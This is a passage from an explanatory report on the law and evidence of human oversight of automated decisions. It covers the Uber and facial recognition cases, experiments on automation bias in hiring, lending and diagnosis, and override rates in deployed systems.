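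Uber disputes the decision. According to Stanciuc, it told reporters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. The claim about deactivations directly contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings, and Uber's records should help a court to settle it. The claim about suspensions also matters legally, because a driver blocked for 20 minutes might struggle to show a significant effect, while one who normally earns €120 a day loses €360 if blocked for three days.

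Uber also called the fine disproportionate. It says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). The EDPB confirms that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that there is no final court decision yet.

The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%. PPC Land notes that the AP has not divided the amount between the automated decisions and the lack of information, so it is unclear how much of the fine is for the missing human review. The fine could fall. An analysis from May 2026 found that companies were challenging, or had overturned, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

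Uber faces a broader claim in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch collective action. The foundation behind it argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software decides which driver to offer a ride. No court has accepted this argument. If one did, human review would hardly be practical, because passengers expect a car within minutes and nobody could study each offer before it went out. Uber would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as contractual necessity.

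### Human checks on facial recognition matches

The leading British ruling on human checks is *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful. *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable* (Tomlinson, 2020) gives three grounds: the use was not "in accordance with law", as the right to private life requires; the force had not properly assessed the data protection risks; and it had breached the public sector equality duty. That duty requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes, among other groups.

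In *Bridges*, the police force had a "human failsafe" that required two people, including at least one police officer, to decide to act on a facial recognition match before officers intervened. The court gave two reasons why this did not satisfy the equality duty. First, the duty concerns the process a public body follows, so it applies whatever the officers decide about a particular match. Second, people make mistakes, especially when they identify faces, which is why judges warn juries about identification evidence.

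Checking each match cannot replace checking the software. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white people walk past a camera, and the software wrongly flags 30 of the Black passers-by and 10 of the white ones. If officers dismiss 80% of the false alerts in each group, they still stop six innocent Black people and two innocent white people. They have avoided 32 mistaken stops, but they are still three times as likely to stop a Black person by mistake. The force has to test the software or compare its results across groups to discover this disparity.

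In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), two High Court judges upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. The claimants argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the technology. The court disagreed because the policy allowed only three types of deployment, set criteria for watchlists and required senior authorisation. It considered these limits materially different from the arrangements ruled unlawful in *Bridges*.

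In February 2024, the software matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. An officer who compares a man's face with a picture of his brother may easily agree with the software. But the claim concerned a policy adopted in September 2024, after the stop, and did not ask the court to decide whether officers had checked the match properly.

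The claimants also did not challenge the policy's proportionality or bring a claim under the equality duty. Page (2026) therefore warns in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* against assuming that the judgment fully settles the legality of facial recognition. The court declined to consider how the policy might apply to permanent cameras. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

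### The duty to inquire before following AI advice

The UK's safeguards for automated decisions stop applying once a human is meaningfully involved. Public authorities may then be subject to an older rule from the 1976 *Tameside* case, in which the government tried to stop a newly elected council from keeping its grammar schools. The Secretary of State doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools.

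The order was unlawful. Lord Diplock asked whether the Secretary of State had considered the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat, but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them. Lawyers now use the term *Tameside* duty for this obligation to find out enough before making a decision.

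In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that the duty also covers officials who follow AI recommendations. If a recommendation materially influences the decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The extent of the inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system.

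A council officer might use software that ranks families by urgency to decide who gets emergency housing. Checking that the software has the right number of children for each family would cover the facts of the case. On Huq's argument, the council might also need to know whether anyone has tested the software on similar families, and whether it regularly underestimates certain risks, such as domestic violence. The council could check this before introducing the software and again after major updates, so the officer would not have to investigate the supplier every day.

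The main difficulty is how much freedom courts give authorities over their inquiries. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, an expert on administrative law, questions whether this standard is demanding enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more officials rely on a system, the more central information about it becomes.

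Huq's reading fits the earlier cases and would avoid a separate test for AI. But a family challenging the council would have to show that the missing information was important enough to make the decision irrational, which is hard if the family does not know how the software works. Huq is proposing how courts should apply the duty, and does not rely on a ruling that has applied it to AI. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* also warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the quality of the data behind it.

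The duty applies to public authorities, so it would not help a driver whom Uber suspends or an applicant whom a private employer rejects.

### How the outcomes compare

| Case | What the humans did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA, 2023 | Banks relied strongly on an automated score | Producing the score can itself be an automated decision |
| Uber appeal, 2023 | Staff in Krakow reviewed fraud allegations | The reviews were only symbolic |
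| Uber fine, 2026 | Nobody took part, according to the AP | A fine of €824,990,000, under appeal |
| *Bridges*, 2020 | Two people decided whether to act on a match | The check did not satisfy the equality duty |
| *Thompson and Carlo*, 2026 | The court did not examine the check on the match | The police policy was lawful |

Judges in Amsterdam and London both refused to accept the presence of a human as a complete defence, but for different reasons. In the Amsterdam case, Uber's reviewers did too little to count as decision-makers. In *Bridges*, the equality duty required the police force to find out whether its software was biased, however good its reviewers were.

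The EU cases in the table are about companies and data protection, whereas the British ones are about the police and public law, so the table is not a straightforward contrast between European and British judges. No British court has yet given a comparable ruling on a private company's reviewers. One could take the SCHUFA ruling into account but would not have to follow it, because the CJEU decided the case after the UK left the EU.

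### Whether Uber's suspensions would break UK law today

If the events behind the Dutch fine had happened in the UK after 5 February 2026, the suspensions would still have been significant decisions made solely by software. That would no longer have made them unlawful, as long as Uber met the UK's conditions for automated decisions.

Failing to properly inform drivers about an automated decision, the AP's other finding, would probably still breach both Article 22C and the UK's general transparency rules. The general duty to process data fairly would also apply, so a driver could object if the software treated every unusual route as fraud.

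The facts of the 2023 Amsterdam case might look worse under UK law than the fully automated suspensions. The drivers in that case had no chance to be heard and could not get a proper explanation. A British company that treated symbolic reviews as human decisions, and therefore offered none of the safeguards, would break the law, but one that openly left the decision to software, explained it and gave drivers a prompt human review might comply.

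Some drivers in Britain may still be able to rely on EU law. The EU GDPR covers data processing by a company's EU establishment, even when the people concerned live elsewhere. If Uber's Dutch company is responsible for the decision, a driver in Leeds could have a claim in Amsterdam that would fail under UK law alone.

No British fine comparable to the AP's was known by early December 2026. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a lack of power does not explain the difference. The absence of such a fine does not prove that British companies comply, because people who do not know that software made a decision have little reason to complain about it.

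## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

A court can find that a reviewer took a real part in a decision without asking whether the review improved it. EU and UK rules are both based on the assumption that human review usually improves decisions, because a competent person with the right information and the authority to disagree will notice and correct a machine's mistakes. Experiments can test this assumption because researchers know the right answers and can compare people who see different AI advice. Most results are discouraging, although some arrangements work much better than others.

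### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), tested whether human overseers catch errors in hiring and lending, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or a loan.

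The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks. They spent five minutes adding up numbers, and they played a game in which they received a loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to repay. The professionals did not see these results, but they earned more if they hired someone who had solved many sums or lent to someone who had repaid a lot.

Each professional chose from 12 pairs of applicants after seeing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. One group of 460 decided without AI, 477 saw grades from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they were using, and warned those using the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

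The warning did not make participants more wary. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one and afterwards rated the two as equally fair. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the discriminatory AI, which also made participants less likely to choose Italians. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer report on the experiment, finds that the gender preference reversed mainly among male professionals.

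Yet these people often didn't follow the AI's grades. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Not following the grades cost them money, according to the averages in the longer report.

| Group | Result of the applicants people chose | Result if they had followed the AI |
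|---|---|---|
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Lending, discriminatory AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 sums solved | – |
| Hiring, discriminatory AI | 59.9 sums solved | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 sums solved | 61.2 |

The professionals who decided alone did no better than picking applicants at random. The AI's advantage may be somewhat inflated because the researchers tested it on the same 528 people they had trained it on.

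Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, which is the only one of the two that Article 14 of the AI Act names. A reminder to be sceptical would have addressed the wrong problem, since participants already ignored most of the good advice while still adopting some of the machine's prejudice.

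The experiment also shows a limit of the legal test for human involvement. These professionals saw the applicants' data, could disagree with the AI and often did, so a data protection authority would probably accept that they took a real part in each decision. Their involvement still did not prevent discrimination.

The task was artificial, and participants typically earned only €4 to €6 from their choices. Recruiters who will work with the person they hire may take more care. But in follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals gave reasons that would also apply at work. They put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, received no feedback on whether their choices were right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Among all participants, those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, so a staff survey would be poor evidence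 of how overseers behave.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. The researchers gave half the physicians its normal recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

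Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with normal advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants listed the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with normal advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

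These averages understate the damage because they include the three cases in which both groups received normal advice. If that advice helped both groups equally, the whole loss came from the other three cases and averaged about 28 points per case.

The trial shows that training did not make these doctors immune. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, that the trial cannot show whether training helped because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show how the doctors would have done alone. Errors appeared in half the cases, far more than most doctors would meet in practice, which could have made the participants more suspicious than usual. If so, rarer errors might be even harder to catch.

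Sánchez also describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. It fell less among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

An AI can also mislead overseers by failing to flag a problem. In one study, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it illustrates a problem that an override button cannot solve, because the AI had marked nothing for the readers to override.

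### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard meta-analysis on this question, covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Measured against that second benchmark, combinations did worse in decision-making tasks, which are what oversight law mostly covers, and when the AI alone outperformed the person. They did better when the person alone outperformed the AI. The EDPS likewise calls it misleading to assume that combining people and machines is inherently superior.

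AI has improved considerably since those experiments, so adding a person probably now lowers performance on more tasks. In a later trial of fifty physicians described by Sánchez, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on complex written cases, while physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%.

Results were better in a Swedish breast-screening trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two people read each one. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it could not measure how much the radiologists added to the AI.

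Sánchez suggests the difference may come from how easily people can check the output. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, oversight should work better when an underwriter can compare a figure with the original payslip than when the software gives only a credit score.

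### Whether AI use erodes the overseer's skill

A person who relies on a machine for months may also become worse at noticing what it misses. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. Sánchez reports that they compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

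The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This was a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the researchers did not randomly assign the examinations, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill would last.

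A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. This final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

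The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because the Norwegian results for experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish estimate. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to reveal much about any of the three. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible but not established risk. A hospital could monitor for it by having doctors do some examinations without AI and comparing their results over time.

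### When a reviewer lowers the number of errors

Reviewers can correct wrong outputs, but they can also overturn correct ones. Whether they reduce the total number of errors depends on three quantities:

- *e*, the share of the software's outputs that are wrong
- *c*, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns

A reviewer lowers the total number of errors when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 loan decisions and a reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong ones.

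| Software error rate | Correct decisions overturned | Errors without a reviewer | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 4% | 5% | 40 | 24 | 48 | 64 |
| 4% | 2% | 40 | 24 | 19 | 35 |

In the first two rows, the reviewer is equally skilled and only the software changes. The reviewer reduces total errors when the software is wrong 10% of the time but increases them when it is wrong 4% of the time. The reviewer makes no net difference when the software's error rate is about 7.7%. A lender that improves its software and keeps the same review process could therefore make more mistakes than if it had removed the reviewer.

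Whether to keep the reviewer also depends on how harmful the different errors are. In the second row, the reviewer corrects 24 errors and adds 48, which is worthwhile only if each corrected error would have done more than twice as much harm as each added one. This could easily be true if the corrected errors are missed tumours and the added ones are unnecessary scans.

Reviewing fewer cases can also leave fewer errors. Suppose the software in the second row marks 100 of its decisions as uncertain, and these include 30 of its 40 errors. If the reviewer checks only those 100 and is as accurate as before, about 26 errors remain instead of 64. This depends on how well the software identifies decisions that might be wrong, and the EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably detect their own limits.

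Data protection law complicates this approach, because the 900 unchecked decisions would be solely automated and a French lender would need an exception for them. The UK rule makes the more accurate process easier to adopt in this example, but it would also let a lender drop a reviewer who was doing useful work.

### Green's argument for institutional oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such findings undermine oversight rules. Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The rules may then do harm by making it easier to justify using a flawed system. For example, a welfare office that buys an unreliable fraud detector can assure its critics that an official makes every final decision. If the detector wrongly accuses a family, the office and the supplier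 can blame that official for failing to notice.

Green would make institutional oversight the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The agency would then have to let the public review this justification and get democratic approval before using the algorithm. For the fraud detector, the welfare office would need to show in advance that its officials can recognise false accusations.

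EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's summary of its own experiment, also recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system. Individual overseers would stay but receive data on their own performance and biases, and organisations would monitor the results of their decisions.

One reply to Green is that better design can make people better overseers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis to physicians. Step-by-step explanations improved their accuracy by 12.2% over having no AI and by 7.2% over seeing the diagnosis without an explanation. A list of possible diagnoses did less well. Providers can change the format of an explanation, and Article 14 covers it.

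People may also question a machine more readily than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. Green's concern holds here, since good reviewers did not make up for a weaker system.

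The evidence on training is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites research suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they are trained in it, but the doctors in the Pakistani trial had such training and still followed bad advice. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds of practice and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also says that oversight sometimes succeeds, for example when child welfare experts corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

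Institutional oversight also has limits. A public panel can reject an unreliable fraud detector, but it won't review the individual cases in which the detector wrongly accuses a family. Its members could also approve systems out of habit, as individual reviewers do. Green's proposal is for government, where public approval makes more sense than it would for a private lender's software. His demand for evidence is easier to extend to companies. Walter (2023), writing for the German economic research institute ZEW while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that nobody should rely on human oversight where tests show that it fails to prevent harm.

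### What it costs to test oversight

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares checklists with empirical tests. Checklists are quick, and auditors already use them. But the employer of the physicians in Pakistan could have ticked a box for training, which would not have shown whether the physicians caught errors. An auditor could also always add more items, such as the overseers' skills or the maximum length of a shift.

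An empirical test measures how well overseers detect errors and override the outputs they should. An organisation needs specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction to design the test and interpret the results. It may have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Small companies would find such testing particularly hard to afford.

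To estimate a recruiter's detection rate to within about ten percentage points, a tester needs about 100 errors. If the software is wrong 4% of the time, the recruiter would have to review 2,500 applications to encounter that many, which would take 125 hours at three minutes each. Planting 100 errors among 500 applications would reduce the review time to 25 hours. But a recruiter who finds that one application in five contains an error will soon start looking for them, so the shorter test may overstate how many errors the recruiter would normally catch.

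The tester must also count the correct outputs that the recruiter overturns. Otherwise, a recruiter who rejected every output would get a perfect score.

The paper suggests combining the methods by using an empirical test where a checklist leaves the answer unclear. That would keep costs down, but a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong. The paper's warning about the lack of a concrete standard is more serious, because a company could defend almost any arrangement as the best possible after something goes wrong.

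### Which rules require proof that oversight works

The experiments apply equally to both regimes, since a radiologist in the UK is as likely as one in the EU to miss a tumour that the software failed to mark. But neither regime generally requires organisations to measure how many errors their overseers catch. The AI Act comes closer to requiring this of providers because it requires oversight to be effective, and the draft European standard may add a test for automation bias. Neither Article 26 of the Act nor the ICO's draft criteria require deployers to test their overseers' performance.

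In finance, the UK's Consumer Duty may require more useful evidence than the AI Act does, because customers' outcomes depend on the software and the underwriters together. The experts and policymakers in the JRC study also wanted organisations to assess real results rather than just compliance with rules.

A lender can see whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. The JRC researchers could compare both groups because they already knew how much every applicant had repaid. To find out whether its underwriters catch wrongful refusals, a lender would have to plant some among the cases they review, or approve a few applicants it would normally refuse.

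The two regimes would probably treat a failed test differently. If recruiters in Lyon missed most of the planted errors, then from December 2027 the French authority could cite the result as evidence that the provider's oversight measures were ineffective, or that the employer had not given its staff enough support. If recruiters in Leeds did equally badly after reading every application carefully, the ICO would struggle to argue that they were not meaningfully involved.

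## How human review works in deployed systems

Evidence from deployed systems shows how people review AI outputs when thousands of real cases arrive and a manager wants them cleared. In an experiment, by contrast, participants know that someone is studying them, and the researchers set their workload. The main weakness of evidence from deployed systems is that usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong.

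The simplest measure of human review is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. A low rate may mean that the software is good or that the reviewers are not paying attention, so two hypothetical welfare offices could have the same rate for different reasons.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 8 | 8 |
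| Correct outputs overturned | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors after review | 4 | 94 |

Reviewers in Office A catch 80% of the software's errors, and those in Office B catch 8%. To detect this difference, someone would have to decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the software's answer.

### Override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures published by the digital rights group Panoptykon. The research group AlgorithmWatch attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. These reasons are better evidence of weak review than the rate, because they would discourage a clerk from correcting a profile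 that was plainly wrong.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, not a statute, governed the profiling. The ruling did not depend on how carefully clerks had checked the profiles. The government scrapped the scheme the following year.

Spanish police use software called VioGén to assess the risk that a violent partner will attack again. Officers could raise its rating but kept it in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation. Spain introduced a new version in 2025, so that rate may not describe what officers do now. In Catalonia, prison staff disagreed with RisCanvi, which estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, in 3.2% of cases, the newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021.

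Later events do not easily show whether an officer was right to override VioGén. If an officer raises a woman's risk rating, the extra protection she gets may prevent an attack, and the override would then look like a mistake.

### What the ICO found in British recruitment

The most detailed British evidence covers how people review job applications, not how often they disagree with the software. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. The report concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards.

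Most of these employers believed their tools only supported decisions. According to the ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, they generally told hiring managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and select by hand who advanced. But they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates' scores or answers.

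In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green and lets the manager read their answers. The manager has been trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and rejects the red ones after a glance. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though a trained manager who can see the answers clicks the button.

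Two applicants for the same job can have different legal positions if a human makes a real decision to hire one but software rejects the other. The rejected applicant should have the safeguards that apply to automated decisions. An employer that labels the whole process "human-reviewed" will miss this difference.

The volume of applications explains much of the problem. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. If its tool marked 6,000 of them red, reading those at three minutes each would take 300 hours, while glancing at each for five seconds would take just over eight. If managers also rejected 450 candidates marked green after reading their answers, the company could point to 450 disagreements with the tool, although nobody had read a red application. An override rate is more informative if the employer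 calculates it separately for each colour.

Because the employers mistakenly thought they were not making automated decisions, they had not set up the specific safeguards for them, and many did not tell candidates that software might make the decision. Candidates usually knew that a tool was involved because they had to complete its tests, but the privacy information was often general or referred them to the supplier's policy. Many employers had an ordinary procedure for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on. A few regularly checked outcomes for bias.

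The findings leave out the yes-or-no questions that employers often asked first, such as whether the applicant had the right to work in the UK. The ICO does not count the result of such a fixed rule as an automated decision, as in its payment card example. An applicant who ticks the wrong box by mistake therefore has no right to human review under the rules on automated decisions.

The employers volunteered for the study, and the ICO did not audit them or examine outcomes, so the study cannot show how many good candidates the managers missed or how common the problem is across the economy. Practice elsewhere may be worse, because employers with something to hide had little reason to take part. On the other hand, the participants mainly used these tools for high-volume and early-career recruitment, where careful review is hardest, so their practice would differ considerably from that of a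 small firm that reads every CV.

Other employers openly automate rejections. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or accept that the software decides and apply the safeguards for automated decisions. EU law still restricts the second option more tightly, as the law firm Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) notes.

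The ICO had noted in an earlier study that many developers did not design or market their tools to make decisions, but employers were using the scores that way. It now expects developers to review their design and marketing, and suggests that this may involve new advice for customers.

### How much checking organisations report

Organisations' own accounts are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its output. In the same research, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight.

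Most employers in the recruitment study could truthfully have counted themselves among the 84%, because their managers did look at a dashboard. A survey question about whether anyone checks the output does not distinguish a three-minute reading from a glance. The ICO concludes that oversight varies widely.

The same difficulty affects estimates of how common automated decisions are. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making, though the figure was 10% among large ones. The impact assessment suggests that many firms describe their systems as decision support, and infers that the true figure is low because people remain involved. The recruitment study suggests another explanation, that some of those firms are making solely automated decisions without realising it. Both explanations may be partly right, but a survey that relies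 on firms' own labels cannot show how much each contributes.

### What banks and insurers report

In the Bank of England and FCA survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 financial firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system could make a range of decisions itself but was designed to involve a human in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

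The survey's 55% counts any degree of automation, so it does not mean that software alone made decisions about customers in more than half of cases.

The next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which asked about AI agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents.

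| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Firms were more than twice as likely to report having agents that act within fixed rules as agents that must ask a person before certain actions, though they could report more than one kind. Oversight of agents that act within fixed rules depends largely on whether someone chose sensible rules and notices when those rules stop working.

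The 2% figure from 2024 is a share of AI uses and the one from 2026 is a share of firms with a certain kind of agent, so together they are not evidence that nothing has changed. Neither figure reflects the number of decisions made, so a bank whose autonomous agent handles 100,000 cases a year adds as much to the second figure as a broker whose agent handles ten.

Firms are still cautious about giving agents the most sensitive tasks. No more than 9% were using agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Automated customer communications were more common, at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned uses. These answers cover only agents, so they do not show how often firms refuse loans based on an older credit-scoring model without an underwriter reading the file.

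Firms' controls seem to lag behind their policies. In the full survey, 94% of firms had a firm-wide AI policy, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews of their systems. In the 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from someone else. An underwriter at such a firm may be allowed to overrule a score without knowing when to do so.

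Some in the industry doubt that human approval can keep pace with AI. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that participants told the Bank of England that agents and generative AI were straining existing controls as these systems moved into core processes. Their accounts describe pressure on reviewers but do not measure how many errors reviewers miss.

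### A Home Office tool that makes disagreement harder

Human review can also depend on how much work it takes to disagree with the system. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases for immigration action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials that refer to recommendations on deportation, bail conditions and applications under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets eligible EU citizens and their families stay in the UK. Officials had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

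Suppose an official receives 60 recommendations a day and doubts 12 of them. If explaining each rejection takes five minutes, rejecting all 12 takes an hour, while accepting them takes almost no time. This gives the official an incentive to accept them, even without pressure from a manager.

Asking officials to explain why they rejected a recommendation is sensible, because the explanation can reveal a fault in the tool and may discourage them from overturning good recommendations on a hunch. But wrongly accepting a recommendation can do at least as much harm, and the record then doesn't show whether anyone considered the case. The Home Office could ask for a short reason whether officials accept or reject a recommendation. If that took too long, it could require reasons for only a random sample of acceptances.

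In a statement that the ICO quotes, the Home Office says IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool", is not trained and does no profiling. A member of staff considers each recommendation. Staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and are encouraged to reject any they think inappropriate. Having no targets removes one source of pressure, but rejecting a recommendation still takes more work than accepting it.

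Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool on 18 August 2025 (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). Computer Weekly describes a 94-page legal submission. Lawyers for affected migrants, quoted by Privacy International, say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. This fits the design in the training materials, but the lawyers see only their own clients' cases and cannot say how often it happens. An acceptance rate would help, especially alongside a fresh review of some accepted cases.

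The AI Act might not cover a similar tool in an EU country. Annex III includes immigration among its sensitive areas, but the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If the Home Office's description is accurate, such a tool might fall outside Article 14, even though an official using it faces the same temptation to agree with it.

### What outsiders can check

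Since 2024, UK central government departments and arm's-length bodies have had to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions with a public effect or deals directly with the public. The public register of these records had more than 100 entries by November 2025, according to the ICO's impact assessment, including tools for scoring Universal Credit risk, detecting welfare fraud and choosing tax investigations. Private employers and banks do not have to publish such records.

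The AI Act will create two further sources. Providers of most Annex III systems will have to register them in an EU database, as will public bodies that use them, and high-risk systems will have to generate logs automatically. For most Annex III systems, neither duty applies until December 2027.
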